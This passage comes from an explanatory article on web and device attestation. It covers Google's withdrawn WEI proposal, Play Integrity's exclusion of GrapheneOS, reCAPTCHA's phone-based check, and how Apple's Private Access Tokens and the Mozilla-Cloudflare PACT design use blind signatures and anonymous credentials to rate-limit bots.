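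Like Schoen's owner override, the holdback makes attestations less reliable so that a recipient can't safely use them against the owner. But here the platform withholds tokens at random, and the people it chooses bear the inconvenience for everyone else. At the W3C meeting that September, Pfeiffenberger conceded that neither the browser nor the user had an incentive to maintain the holdback, and that users could override it. The minutes don't record his reasoning, but a browser that quietly withheld fewer tokens would spare its users some CAPTCHAs, and its competitors would be under pressure to do the same.

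Someone would have had to enforce the rate against the interests of nearly everyone involved, including Google, and WEI did not provide for that. This is a more serious defect than a badly chosen percentage.

### Opposition and withdrawal

Wiser told Chromium's developers on 8 May 2023 that the team intended to build a prototype, first for Android. There was no specification yet. Such a notice lets Chromium engineers write code that stays switched off for ordinary users, but a trial on real websites needs separate approval. One early objector had a rooted phone, which gives its owner full control of the operating system, and expected to lose access to parts of the web. Wiser replied, "I have the same concerns", and pointed to the stated goal that people should be able to browse without attestation.

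The wider public noticed the proposal in July. Palmer urged the team to retract it, arguing in part that publishers would start rejecting browsers that supported extensions. Alex Russell, a Microsoft engineer who works on Chromium, was more sympathetic, but asked whether WEI would entrench the two companies that dominate mobile phones and whether users would have any control over it. Some of the hostility elsewhere was abusive. On 28 July Byers, one of the people whose approval the proposal needed, wrote of physical threats and doxxing (publishing people's private details). In the same message, he said that he would not personally approve even a trial of the proposal as it stood.

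Mozilla formally opposed WEI that year. It argued that anyone who implements the common standards is automatically part of the web, whatever their hardware or software. It also warned that detecting "non-human traffic" would obstruct software that people rely on, including assistive technology, search engines' crawlers, archiving tools and automated tests. These programs fetch pages meant for people and then transform or index them for people. Mozilla thought the holdback was unlikely to work and would not adequately address this concern. Reports that the W3C's Technical Architecture Group had also issued a critique were wrong. Moon (2023), answering a query on the group's mailing list, wrote that the group had done nothing official about WEI.

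EFF's objection was much the same as Schoen's two decades earlier, but it did not want a ban on attestation. It thought attestation could help with checking voting machines, or let human rights workers find out from a trusted expert whether a government had put spyware on their phones. It also granted that there was "arguably some truth" to the benefits Google's engineers claimed for websites.

The engineers' best argument was that, without attestation, sites would turn to more intrusive checks. Many already rely on fingerprinting, which means collecting details such as fonts and screen size until the combination is nearly unique. Fingerprinting helps detect bots, but it also makes a person recognisable from one site to the next, so browser makers were restricting access to those details. In their GitHub reply, the WEI team warned that sites would respond with more compulsory logins, more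 invasive fingerprinting, and more SMS checks and CAPTCHAs. A token that gave a one-word verdict and did not identify the user could be more private than any of these.

Part of the urgency was misplaced. Wiser had cited the coming end of third-party cookies, which record people's activity across different websites, but Fortune (2024) reported in July of that year that Google had all but abandoned its plan to remove them from Chrome. The forecast has held up well, though. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Sites increasingly ask for an email address or a login, or tell visitors to turn off their VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. Mozilla agrees with much of this account of the problem but does not accept WEI as the solution, calling it "the blunt version" of attestation for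 the web.

It is less clear that WEI would have replaced the intrusive methods. At the W3C meeting, Martin Thomson of Mozilla doubted that sites could be persuaded to give up fingerprinting, and feared that any additional information would just improve the fingerprints. Per Bjorke, from Google's ad fraud team, explained that fingerprinting is hard to give up because fraudsters can fake any single detail but haven't worked out how all the details are normally distributed among real visitors. The holdback also meant that a site that admitted people without tokens would still need some way to check them, and the obvious options were the fingerprinting and CAPTCHAs it already used.

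By the time of that meeting, Google had given up on the original plan. Pfeiffenberger said it was "stopping exploration of WEI on the web", and that it was critical not to ship anything that required particular browsers or configurations. He acknowledged that the holdback had not done enough to address concerns about openness. Nick Doty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who was thanked in the explainer for early advice, objected to any suggestion that those concerns were new, because people had raised them before the public reaction.

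Pfeiffenberger now wanted to work on the smaller problem of showing that a request comes from a single user who is within a site's limit. He said a solution should work even for someone who had unlocked their phone's start-up software or altered its motherboard. John Wilander of Apple asked why the site couldn't just tell the browser to allow ten requests a day. The answer was that users can modify their browsers, so the limit has to rest on something an attacker can't cheaply multiply. The price of a phone mattered under WEI for the same reason, but the scarce item no longer has to be a phone running approved software.

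On 2 November Wiser announced that the team would stop pursuing WEI and remove its code from Chromium. EFF credits public outrage with ending the project. The outrage clearly mattered, but another browser maker also opposed WEI, as did one of the people who would have had to approve its trial, and Google's own engineers had stopped defending its central safeguard.

### The version for embedded media

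Google kept a narrower form of the idea. Android apps can display web pages through a component called WebView, which lets the app alter the page or intercept what the user does on it. On the day WEI ended, Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced a trial of an Android WebView Media Integrity API, which lets a company streaming video or audio into such a page check the device and the surrounding app. The check returns a coarse verdict with no identifier for the user or device. It works only on Android devices with Google's services installed, and Google said it had no plans to extend it to browsers or beyond embedded media.

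The explainer had already treated WebView as a special case. Apps could get more detailed attestations directly from Android and pass them to a web page, so the engineers saw less danger of lock-in there. They also thought it reasonable to reveal which app was involved. The bank in their example needs this information because a fraudulent app running on the victim's genuine phone would pass a check of the device alone.

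The new interface reveals the app's identity unless the app's developer opts out. Google's *Webkit* (2026), the release notes for the relevant Android library, records that a January 2024 version let developers turn the feature off or withhold the app's identity, either for all sites or for chosen ones. According to Google's *WebViewMediaIntegrityApiStatusConfig*, the reference page for these controls, the feature is on by default and shares the app's identity. The library offers no equivalent controls to the person using the phone.

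## Play Integrity and reCAPTCHA on Android phones

Android apps already have much of what WEI's engineers wanted to give websites. An app can check with Google whether it is running on a phone Google recognises, and the company behind the app can block the phone if Google doesn't recognise it. Google first offered this check through SafetyNet. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), Google announced a replacement, the Play Integrity API, in 2022 and finished shutting SafetyNet down in January 2025.

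Elliott and Lynch (2025), two Google product managers, name Uber, TikTok and Stripe among the companies that use Play Integrity. They report that apps using its features have 80% less unauthorised use, on average, than other apps. Because this compares different apps, some of the gap may come from other defences that companies using Play Integrity also have.

### What a phone needs to pass

When an app requests a Play Integrity verdict, Google's servers assess signals from the phone and return the verdict, which the app's own server reads. By default, the verdict covers which app made the request, whether Google Play installed it, and whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device. Google is therefore the verifier, and the app's operator, such as a bank or game company, is the relying party.

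The part of the result about the phone has three levels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the requirements that took effect in May 2025. Basic integrity requires a physical Android device whose hardware can produce an attestation. The phone may be rooted, and its bootloader, the software that loads the operating system, may be unlocked. Device integrity requires a locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the phone's manufacturer. Strong integrity also requires security updates from the last year for every part of the system.

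Google made these changes partly to stop people from faking a passing result. It predicted on the Android Developers Blog (2024) that using more hardware-backed signals would make the checks much harder and more expensive to bypass. The changes would also cut the number of device signals Google has to collect by about 90%, which is a gain in privacy.

Google's certification excludes most alternative operating systems. To be certified, a device must ship with Google Play Protect, a set of anti-malware features, and its software must pass hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and follow Android's security model. Even a secure operating system can't qualify without Google's software. GrapheneOS, the modified version of Android whose exclusion from banking apps had alarmed Stallman, says it fails because it does not license Google Mobile Services, the package that includes the Play Store.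 It objects that certification also requires bundling the Chrome browser.

The service also favours Google's app store. Only developers registered with Google can request the basic and strong levels, and only for copies of an app that Google Play installed or updated. Any developer can request the default verdict up to 10,000 times a day, but must publish on Google Play to apply for a higher limit.

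Google says that Play Integrity doesn't block anyone and that "developers choose how to act on those signals". It suggests mild responses, such as asking for further proof of identity when someone creates an account on a less trusted phone, or putting a game's players with less trusted phones on the same server. But Play Integrity has no counterpart to WEI's holdback. A bank that refuses every phone without the device verdict loses few customers other than those with uncertified systems, so it has little reason to choose a milder response.

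### Accepting another system's key

Android has another attestation interface that lets an app's developer decide which operating systems to accept. Google requires phones that launched with Android 8 or later to support it. GrapheneOS's developer guide describes a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to generate a new key.
2. The hardware returns a certificate for that key. It contains a signed description of the phone's state, including the date of its security updates, the identity of the app and a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system.
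3. The app's server follows the chain of certificates to a root key it trusts, usually Google's, and checks that nobody has revoked a key along the way.
4. The server reads the boot state. "Verified" means that the phone started its manufacturer's system. "SelfSigned" means that it started a system signed with someone else's key, with the bootloader locked.
5. If the state is "SelfSigned", the server looks for the fingerprint on its own list of accepted systems.

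The app can then sign its messages with the new key, which shows that they come from the same app on the same phone.

To accept GrapheneOS, a developer adds its fingerprints to the list in the last step. GrapheneOS publishes 21 fingerprints, one for each supported phone from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a, in a signed file that a server can download. The file includes only models that still get proper security updates for their kernel, drivers and firmware.

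The table compares how the two interfaces would describe four phones running Android 13 or later.

| Phone | Highest Play Integrity level | Description from hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Certified system, updated this month | Strong | Manufacturer's system, recent updates |
| Certified system, last updated two years ago | Device | Manufacturer's system, old updates |
| GrapheneOS, bootloader locked, updated this month | Basic | GrapheneOS's key, recent updates |
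| Altered system, bootloader unlocked | Basic | Unverified system |

Play Integrity gives the last two phones the same verdict, although hardware attestation can distinguish them. Its strong level is built on hardware attestation, so Google could add GrapheneOS's fingerprints to its allowlist. Google chose to leave them out, and the cryptography would work equally well with a different list.

Google can defend the list it keeps on the grounds that certification means somebody has tested the system, which a fingerprint alone can't show. Google says it can't give assurances about the security or privacy of an uncertified system. A developer who uses hardware attestation directly has to judge the system's security and privacy alone, and must also add new fingerprints whenever GrapheneOS supports another phone. Google presents Play Integrity as a way to get the benefits of hardware attestation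 without this complexity, which is a considerable attraction for a small company with no security team.

Hardware attestation also leaves Google with a good deal of power, because Google supplies the keys that phones use to sign these descriptions. GrapheneOS notes that the interface allows other roots of trust, but an app's developer would have to choose to accept them. The interface also does little for someone who compiles their own version of Android and signs it with their own key, since a bank is unlikely to accept a system with one user. GrapheneOS says services shouldn't restrict people's choice of operating system, but it recommends the hardware interface to those that insist on it.

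### Whether the phones that pass are safer

GrapheneOS calls its system "far more secure than anything they permit" and says Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years. The second claim has better evidence than the first.

The device level "does not take into account security patch level", according to a notice on the Android Enterprise Community, a forum for organisations that manage Android phones. Many apps need only this level, which is the default. Google's figures suggest that outdated phones are common. When Google began to require an update from the last year for the strong level, it estimated that strong verdicts on Android 13 and later would fall by about 14.5%. Phones that lost the strong verdict for this reason could still pass at the device level.

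Android 13 came out in 2022, so a phone that has gone ten years without an update must be running a much older version, and Google's new update rule doesn't cover those versions. Play Integrity still answers requests from phones running Android 5, and some requests from phones running Android 4.4. The ten-year figure is therefore consistent with Google's published rules, but GrapheneOS doesn't back it with a test of a particular phone.

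A new Pixel running Google's own fully updated software would get the strong verdict, and whether GrapheneOS is safer than that phone depends on how much protection GrapheneOS's changes add. GrapheneOS has a good complaint either way, because a bank that accepts a certified phone with two-year-old software can't justify refusing a fully updated GrapheneOS phone by saying it wants its customers' phones to be up to date.

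A company that wants up-to-date phones can require the strong level. Microsoft planned to enforce Google's stricter definition by 30 September 2025 in Intune, which employers use to manage staff devices. That policy is clearly connected to security, because phones with old software fail it. But it still excludes GrapheneOS, even with the latest updates.

### Banks, cars and public services

Some banking apps don't work on GrapheneOS. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, explains that many banking apps depend on Google Play services, the background software that Google supplies with certified phones, and that some also reject uncertified devices. GrapheneOS lets people install Play services as an ordinary app without special privileges, but this doesn't help with apps that reject uncertified devices. GrapheneOS now also notifies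 users when an app uses Play Integrity, and lets them block the check for apps that can run without it. Before switching phones, customers can check a crowdsourced list to see which banks' apps work.

GrapheneOS doesn't try to make its phones appear certified, because Google could break the disguise at any time and the project would have to keep repairing it. People once passed other browsers off as Internet Explorer in a similar way, but faking the answer to a hardware-backed check usually requires a key that someone has extracted from another phone.

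In June 2026, GrapheneOS users also became unable to log in to Volkswagen's app, according to Antipov (2026), *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*, which cites the news site Cybernews. They could no longer use it to lock their cars remotely, control charging or see where the cars were. Volkswagen did not answer Cybernews, but its support staff told a customer in an email, quoted by Consumer Rights Wiki, that the app did not support GrapheneOS or LineageOS, another alternative Android system, because it relied on "certified Android standards".

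A carmaker has good reason to be careful about an app that controls a car. According to GrapheneOS, Hyundai and Kia had officially added support for its system a few months earlier, using hardware attestation. If so, a carmaker can check the phone and the app without requiring Google's certification. GrapheneOS asked Volkswagen owners to leave one-star reviews and to demand compensation for features they had lost since buying their cars. On 5 December 2026, the wiki still listed Volkswagen's app among those that exclude alternative systems.

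Bank customers can switch banks, but people have much less choice about a government's identity system. The European Union has drawn complaints over two pieces of software. One is the Android app for its Digital Identity Wallet, which holds official documents. In February 2025, users posted on the project's public code repository, asking the developers to remove the Play Integrity requirement. They reported that it shut out GrapheneOS, LineageOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders and some older devices. In December 2026, Consumer Rights Wiki still described the app as enforcing the check.

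The other is the EU's age-verification app, which lets people prove to a website that they are old enough to use it. In July 2025 critics objected that it required either an iPhone or an Android device approved by Google. Its developer, Scytales, replied that the app was a white-label template for others to adapt and release. If so, whoever releases a national version can decide whether to keep the check. Many might well keep it simply because it was in the template. In May 2026 GrapheneOS was still complaining that the EU was leading the way in requiring these checks for digital payments, identity and age verification.

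### Using a phone to vouch for a desktop computer

The checks described so far happen inside apps. Google withdrew WEI in 2023, but in April 2026 it announced a way for websites to rely on a similar check even when the visitor is on a desktop computer. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents it as a response to AI agents that browse and buy things on the web. reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA system, traditionally asks people to pick out pictures of things like traffic lights. Google now worries that software can solve these puzzles and that "click farms" can hire people to solve them.

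When reCAPTCHA flags a visitor as suspicious, it can show a QR code in the browser for the visitor to scan with a phone. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* gives a risky online shop order as an example of a possible trigger. After scanning the code, an Android user presses a button to confirm. Google Cloud says that the verification runs in the phone's trusted execution environment, and that separating it from the browser makes large-scale attacks harder. If the visitor is already browsing on a phone, they get a button instead of the QR code.

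Google calls this reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the help page from October 2025, so Google was preparing the feature well before the announcement. The challenge became available for preview on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*. On the same day, Google released a preview of a tool that lets sites write their own rules for when to challenge visitors, based on factors such as a risk score, a network address or the browser's stated identity.

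According to Google, an Android phone qualifies if it has Google Play services version 25.41.30 or later. An iPhone or iPad needs iOS 15 or later, and those on versions 15.0 to 16.4 also need a separate reCAPTCHA app. An Android phone without Play services therefore can't pass, even though an iPhone with no Google software beyond that app can. Google lists no equivalent app for these Android phones.

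GrapheneOS argues that this brings a hardware requirement to Windows, desktop Linux and other systems that had none, because people using them may need an approved phone to pass reCAPTCHA. It also points out that someone with neither an iPhone nor an Android phone would fail on any computer. GrapheneOS believes reCAPTCHA is on so many sites that Google could make an approved phone necessary for an enormous part of the web. Zhen says Google's fraud detection protects more than 14 million domains.

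Doctorow (2026) makes EFF's case against the system in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*. He thinks it will help companies block people who use versions of Android without Google's software, many of whom chose them to escape Google's data collection. To pass the check, they would have to reinstall some of the software they had been avoiding. He sees the system as part of Google's long effort to add technical barriers to the commercial ones it already puts in the way of modified Android.

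Both objections are partly about what Google might do next. GrapheneOS acknowledges that the check currently works on its phones if the user has installed Play services, so Google isn't yet insisting on certification. GrapheneOS expects that to change because it sees no purpose in the scheme other than hardware attestation. Google describes the challenge as experimental and lets people choose a visual or audio puzzle instead of scanning the QR code, although news reports in May said the code would replace the image puzzles.

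A bot that can solve an image puzzle can choose one of these alternatives too, so as long as the puzzles remain, the QR code stops only bots that can't solve them. If Google removes the puzzles, or has sites treat people who use them as more suspicious, the check will work better against bots, but it will also cause the exclusion that GrapheneOS predicts. WEI's holdback involved the same trade-off.

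Doctorow calls the new system "every bit as bad as WEI was". He worries that attestation will let sites turn away people who use ad blockers, or who install extensions to make pages readable with poor eyesight. The new system differs from WEI in that, when someone scans a code from a desktop screen, it attests the phone rather than the desktop browser, so a site can't use it to find out whether that browser blocks ads. It threatens people's choice of phone software much more directly.

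The scan also doesn't prove that a person is there, although Zhen describes it as proof of human presence. The attack Rescorla described against WEI would work here too, because bots could send their QR codes to a rack of qualifying phones. Zhen's more modest aim of making automated fraud "economically unviable" is more plausible. As with WEI, it depends on the price of a phone and the limit on its use. Zhen reports that account takeovers fell by an average of 51%, but this figure is for Google's fraud detection as a whole, so it isn't evidence that the QR code works.

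### Who else could keep the list

Several European companies are promoting Unified Attestation, a system that would give services an alternative to Google's verdicts. GrapheneOS calls it anti-competitive and "far worse" than Android's hardware attestation, because it too would shut people out for using hardware and software that somebody else hadn't approved. A new group would keep the list of approved products, and an operating system would need that group's approval as well as, or instead of, Google's.

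The objection is consistent with GrapheneOS's view of Google, but it doesn't address why services want a shared verifier. Most would rather rely on one list than keep track of a dozen projects. A shared list could be fairer than Google's if any system could join by passing published security tests, without having to bundle anyone's products. It would still exclude people who build their own systems, and GrapheneOS would have to depend on the judgement of its competitors.

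GrapheneOS also argues that Google's conduct is illegal, and its complaint connects attestation with Google's contracts. A phone maker that wants Google's apps has to accept Google's licensing terms, and Play Integrity gives outside companies a convenient way to reject phones without that licence. A contract between Google and a manufacturer can therefore affect whether somebody can use a bank's app. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) notes that Google has already lost court cases over its agreements with manufacturers, including terms that limited their freedom to sell phones with modified versions of Android. GrapheneOS cites South Korea as one place where Google's rules were found illegal. Those cases were about contracts, so they don't settle whether an optional checking service breaks the law when other companies choose to rely on it.

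The dispute became more serious in November 2026. Simons (2026), in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it*, reported the project's allegation that Google had been asking phone makers whether they were working with GrapheneOS and threatening them by citing their licence terms. Such pressure could do GrapheneOS real harm. Until recently it officially supported only Google's Pixel phones, but it has now partnered with Motorola, whose Signature 27 is to come in a GrapheneOS version. The project said it wanted to speak to the US attorney general, and asked its supporters for introductions to prosecutors and regulators. It blamed Google's business side and praised the company's engineers, some of whom had added support for GrapheneOS's browser to Google's software.

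Little public evidence supports these allegations so far. InternetUA's *Google звинуватили у спробі витіснити альтернативний Android* (2026) noted that GrapheneOS had published no proof of threats to any particular company. Simons asked Google and Motorola for comment, but neither had replied when the article appeared on 20 November. Three days later, TechSpot still described the claims as coming from one side.

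GrapheneOS also predicts that Google will stop letting people unlock the bootloader on Pixels, though Google has announced no such plan. If it did, buyers of new Pixels could not install GrapheneOS, so they would not benefit from a bank or carmaker agreeing to accept GrapheneOS's key.

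## Anonymous tokens from Apple and Mozilla's alternative

In 2022, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, a system that lets its devices attest themselves to websites. Few people had objected to it by the time Google proposed WEI. The system uses the Privacy Pass protocol, whose cryptography keeps a website from recognising a device when it returns.

Privacy Pass dates from 2018, when people who used Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses, kept running into Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. As Mozilla recounts, the protocol let someone prove something once, for example by solving a puzzle, and collect tokens to use on later visits. It is now the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026), and Google, Brave and Microsoft all use versions of it. Apple also uses it to admit people to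 its Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute services without linking their activity to their identity.

### Signing a number without seeing it

A Privacy Pass token is essentially a random number signed by an issuer. If the issuer could see the number while signing, it could keep a copy and recognise the token when a website later received it. A blind signature prevents this by having the device disguise the number before the issuer signs it. The device then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid for the original number.

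Apple's tokens use a blind form of RSA, a long-established signature method. The issuer publishes a modulus N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by N. The issuer picks the exponents so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number. Real moduli have more than 600 digits, but N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 are enough to show the procedure.

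1. The device wants a signature on the number 5. It picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
3. The device divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5.

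The issuer in effect computed (5 × 2³)⁷, which equals 5⁷ × 2²¹. Raising 2 to the power 3 and then 7 gives a remainder of 2, so the result has the same remainder as 5⁷ × 2, and dividing by 2 leaves the remainder of 5⁷. That remainder is 14, the same signature the issuer would have produced by signing 5 openly.

The issuer's records contain only 7 and 28. When a website later receives 5 and 14, the issuer can't tell whether its 7 was a disguised 5. A blinding factor of 2 would have turned 5 into 7, but a blinding factor of 4 would have turned 13 into 7 as well, because 13 × 4³ is 832, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. Leaving aside multiples of 3 and 11, every number the issuer might later see has exactly one blinding factor that would have produced 7. All of these numbers fit the record equally well, so the issuer can't identify the right one, however much computing power it has.

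An issuer could still track one person by giving them a public key that nobody else has, since any token that verifies with that key would be theirs. Browsers therefore need a way to check that everyone receives the same key.

### From the phone to the website

*Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), an early specification by engineers from Apple, Google, Fastly and Cloudflare, proposes a way for a service to limit access without tracking its clients' identities. In Apple's system, Apple is the verifier and a separate company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, is the issuer.

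1. The shop's server sends a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone combines a random number with a hash of the challenge, and blinds the result.
3. The phone sends the blinded value to Apple, together with evidence from its secure hardware. Apple checks that the device is genuine and hasn't asked for too many tokens.
4. Apple passes the blinded value to the issuer without identifying the phone. The issuer relies on Apple's check and signs.
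5. The signature travels back through Apple. The phone removes the blinding and gives the finished token to the shop, which checks it with the issuer's public key and can skip the CAPTCHA.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The website, the random number and the signature on it | The issuer's private key, so it can't make its own tokens |
| Apple | Which device wants a token, and how often | Which website it is for, or the finished token |
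| Issuer | That Apple has approved some device | Which device that is, or the finished token |
| Shop | That a trusted issuer signed a token for this challenge | Which device the token came from |

The shop also sees the visitor's network address and anything else the browser normally reveals. The token adds almost nothing to that, and the next token from the same phone will look unrelated.

This arrangement assumes that Apple and the issuer don't pool their records. Blinding hides the number in the token, but not when the phone requested the token. The issuer may also know which website a token is for, and must know this if it enforces a separate limit for each site. Apple knows which device made the request. If the companies matched their records, they could work out which sites a person had visited. Mozilla says the two must be "trusted not to collude", and that users could be tracked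 if they did.

### The approved device behind the token

Under that assumption, Apple's tokens largely answer the privacy objection. But like Direct Anonymous Attestation, they hide which device is reporting and leave the manufacturer to decide which devices qualify. Mozilla objects that a token shows a website that its visitor is "locked into Apple's rules" for acceptable software. If such tokens became common, people would need expensive hardware from a few vendors to use the web, and those vendors would be hard to displace.

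Mozilla also thinks that Apple's design can't simply admit other verifiers. On the open web, any website might want to vouch for people or issue tokens. Nobody could guarantee that all those verifiers and issuers were independent of one another, which is the assumption that protects Apple's users.

Apple nevertheless met much less resistance than Google. On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla called Apple's tokens "also bad, but not as bad as WEI", because they are supposed to attest only to the device. A site can't use them to find out whether the browser blocks ads, or to refuse browsers it doesn't recognise. Apple also presented them as a way to skip CAPTCHAs, which most people are glad to do.

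Apple's limited share of the market probably helped too. A site that admitted only visitors with Apple's tokens would lose everyone on Windows, Android and Linux, so it has to admit visitors without them. This has the effect Google wanted from WEI's holdback, and nobody has to enforce it. But the protection would weaken if other manufacturers issued similar tokens, because a site could then require a token and lose few visitors.

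### Limits tied to something other than hardware

At the W3C meeting in September 2023, after dropping WEI, Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger described Apple's tokens as a scarce resource that must not become a barrier to access. The participants discussed what else could serve as the scarce resource. Ben Savage of Meta suggested government identity systems such as Singapore's, where each person can register only once. Ben VanderSloot of Mozilla found that "scary", because governments or sites might extend its use and people might end up needing US or EU citizenship. Pfeiffenberger raised the possibility of using a Reddit account with a lot of karma, the points that other users award. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare asked whether countries could vouch for people without revealing to the website which country had done so.

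Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, use both of those last ideas. Mozilla has given the fullest explanation of the design, but it is a joint project. Schlesinger (2026), an engineer at Google, reported that the participants worked out the architecture at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office in May 2026. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A first specification followed on 6 July under a new name. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes the roles and the privacy requirements. The IETF has set up a mailing list to discuss it. PACT was not live on 31 July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

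Mozilla observes that bots do harm by working at a scale no human could manage. A site therefore doesn't need to know who its visitors are or what software they run, as long as each stays within a limit. Trusted hardware is scarce enough to base such a limit on, but so are phone numbers, paid subscriptions and, to a lesser degree, established accounts on free services.

Mozilla's example is a VPN subscription. Many sites block VPN users because hundreds of them may share one network address. The VPN company knows that each user pays, and under PACT it could vouch for its users as follows (the figures are invented).

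1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor", a party that already has some reason to trust a user. It gives the subscriber's browser four "Endorsements", which are single-use anonymous tokens.
2. The subscriber visits a news site. The site's "Moderator", which may be the site itself or a service it has chosen, accepts Endorsements from the VPN company, a phone company and a shop.
3. The browser spends one Endorsement and proves that it came from one of the three, without revealing which. In return, the Moderator issues a "Credential" containing a hidden counter set to 50 requests.
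4. On later requests the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether the counter is high enough, and sends back an updated Credential. It can raise the counter for someone who behaves normally, lower it for someone who doesn't, or end the person's access by not sending a new Credential.

The counter is the main technical change from Apple's tokens. Once an issuer has handed out a batch of ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, it can't easily take back one person's share. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger gives three reasons for preferring a credential with a counter: only one request can use it at a time, the issuer can revoke it by declining to renew it, and different sessions can have different limits. The first stops a bot from presenting the same credential in a thousand simultaneous requests.

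Schlesinger and colleagues measure the remaining abuse as X × E, where X is the number of requests a malicious user can make before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements they hold. In the VPN example, that is 50 × 4 = 200 requests per subscription, so a million abusive requests would take 5,000 subscriptions. The Anchor affects the number of requests per subscription as much as the Moderator does. If the Anchor gave out 400 Endorsements instead of four, a million requests would take only 50 subscriptions.

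PACT doesn't establish that a person is present. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) suggests otherwise, reporting that sites with "strong knowledge of personhood" would issue the tokens, but Mozilla wants people to be able to lend their Credentials to AI agents that browse for them. The Credential wouldn't show the Moderator whether the person or the agent was using it, and the person would lose access if the agent misbehaved. A company that runs agents could also act as an Anchor for them, and each site would decide whether to accept its Endorsements. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) had proposed this kind of private rate limit for bots and agents in October 2025.

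### Hiding who vouched

An Endorsement that revealed its Anchor would reveal something about its holder, such as which VPN or newspaper they pay for. The combination of Anchors a person had used could also be distinctive enough to identify them. PACT therefore needs a proof that reveals only that an Endorsement came from an Anchor on the Moderator's list.

The usual technique builds on Schnorr's protocol, the basis of Direct Anonymous Attestation. The verifier ends by checking that t = gˢyᶜ, where t is the prover's first message, c is a random challenge and s is the prover's answer. Someone who knew c in advance could fake the proof by choosing s first and calculating t from the equation. With two Anchors, the prover fakes one proof and does the other honestly. For simplicity, suppose that holding an Endorsement from Anchor A means knowing the secret behind a public value yₐ, and that the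 browser has nothing from Anchor B.

1. For B, the browser makes up its own challenge and answer, and computes a matching first message. For A, it prepares an honest first message. It sends both.
2. The Moderator replies with one random number, c.
3. The browser subtracts its made-up challenge for B from c. The difference becomes the challenge for A, which it answers with the secret.
4. The Moderator checks both equations, and checks that the two challenges add up to c.

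The browser could choose one of the challenges but not both, so it must know one of the secrets. Both challenges look random, so the Moderator can't tell which proof was fake. The same method works with more Anchors. Real Endorsements are signatures rather than bare secrets, but *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes two methods, one of which uses a proof of this type. The browser also chooses a number, which the Anchor signs without seeing it. The Moderator sees the number when the browser spends the Endorsement, and rejects the Endorsement if that number has been used before.

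Unlike Apple's tokens, this design is meant to protect people even if every Anchor and Moderator colludes. Schlesinger and colleagues also want it to withstand future quantum computers, since somebody could record the messages now and analyse them later. But a visitor's Anchor is hidden only among those the Moderator accepts, so a Moderator that accepts just one knows which Anchor the visitor used.

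Timing can also identify people. If a browser fetches an Endorsement when a site asks for one, the Anchor and the site can compare timestamps, much as Apple and its issuer could. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore advise browsers to collect Endorsements beforehand.

### Judging Anchors that Moderators can't see

If a Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it can't tell which Anchors keep vouching for bots. Mozilla admits that sites without this information are likely to stick to well-known Anchors, which could then become gatekeepers themselves.

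Its proposed remedy is to score each Anchor using only totals, with a system such as Prio. To add 1 to an Anchor's total, a browser might split it into 62 and −61 and send each number to a different server. Neither server can work out the browser's contribution from the number it receives. Each server adds up its numbers, and the two combine only their sums. This could work, but it brings back an assumption that PACT otherwise avoids, which is that two parties won't collude. If the servers did, they could recover each browser's contribution. In the July specification, the section on feedback about Anchors is only a placeholder.

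Hiding the Anchor has another drawback. If a Moderator gave more initial access to people with a stronger Anchor, the size of the allowance would reveal which Anchor they had used, so everyone has to start at the level appropriate to the weakest Anchor on the list. If a Moderator would allow 100 requests to a VPN subscriber but only 10 to someone with a free email account, and it accepts both, then both start with 10. Mozilla replies that this applies only at the start, because the Moderator can raise the limit for anyone who behaves well.

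But the Moderator could also raise the starting limit to 100 by dropping the email provider. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a similar problem in Privacy Pass, where verifiers with high standards have little reason to share an issuer with less careful ones. They argue PACT solves this by letting each Moderator choose its own Anchors. But the shared starting limit brings back part of the problem and disadvantages people whose only Endorsements come from free services.

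A few Moderators may come to dominate. One that covers many sites sees more abuse and can apply a single limit across all of them, which makes it more useful to each new site. Mozilla acknowledges that a few companies already dominate bot protection. It says PACT can't reverse this but needn't make it worse, because each site can change its Moderator without asking a dominant vendor. Sites do have that freedom, but one that leaves a large Moderator gives up what that Moderator has learned about abuse elsewhere.

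### Tokens that become compulsory

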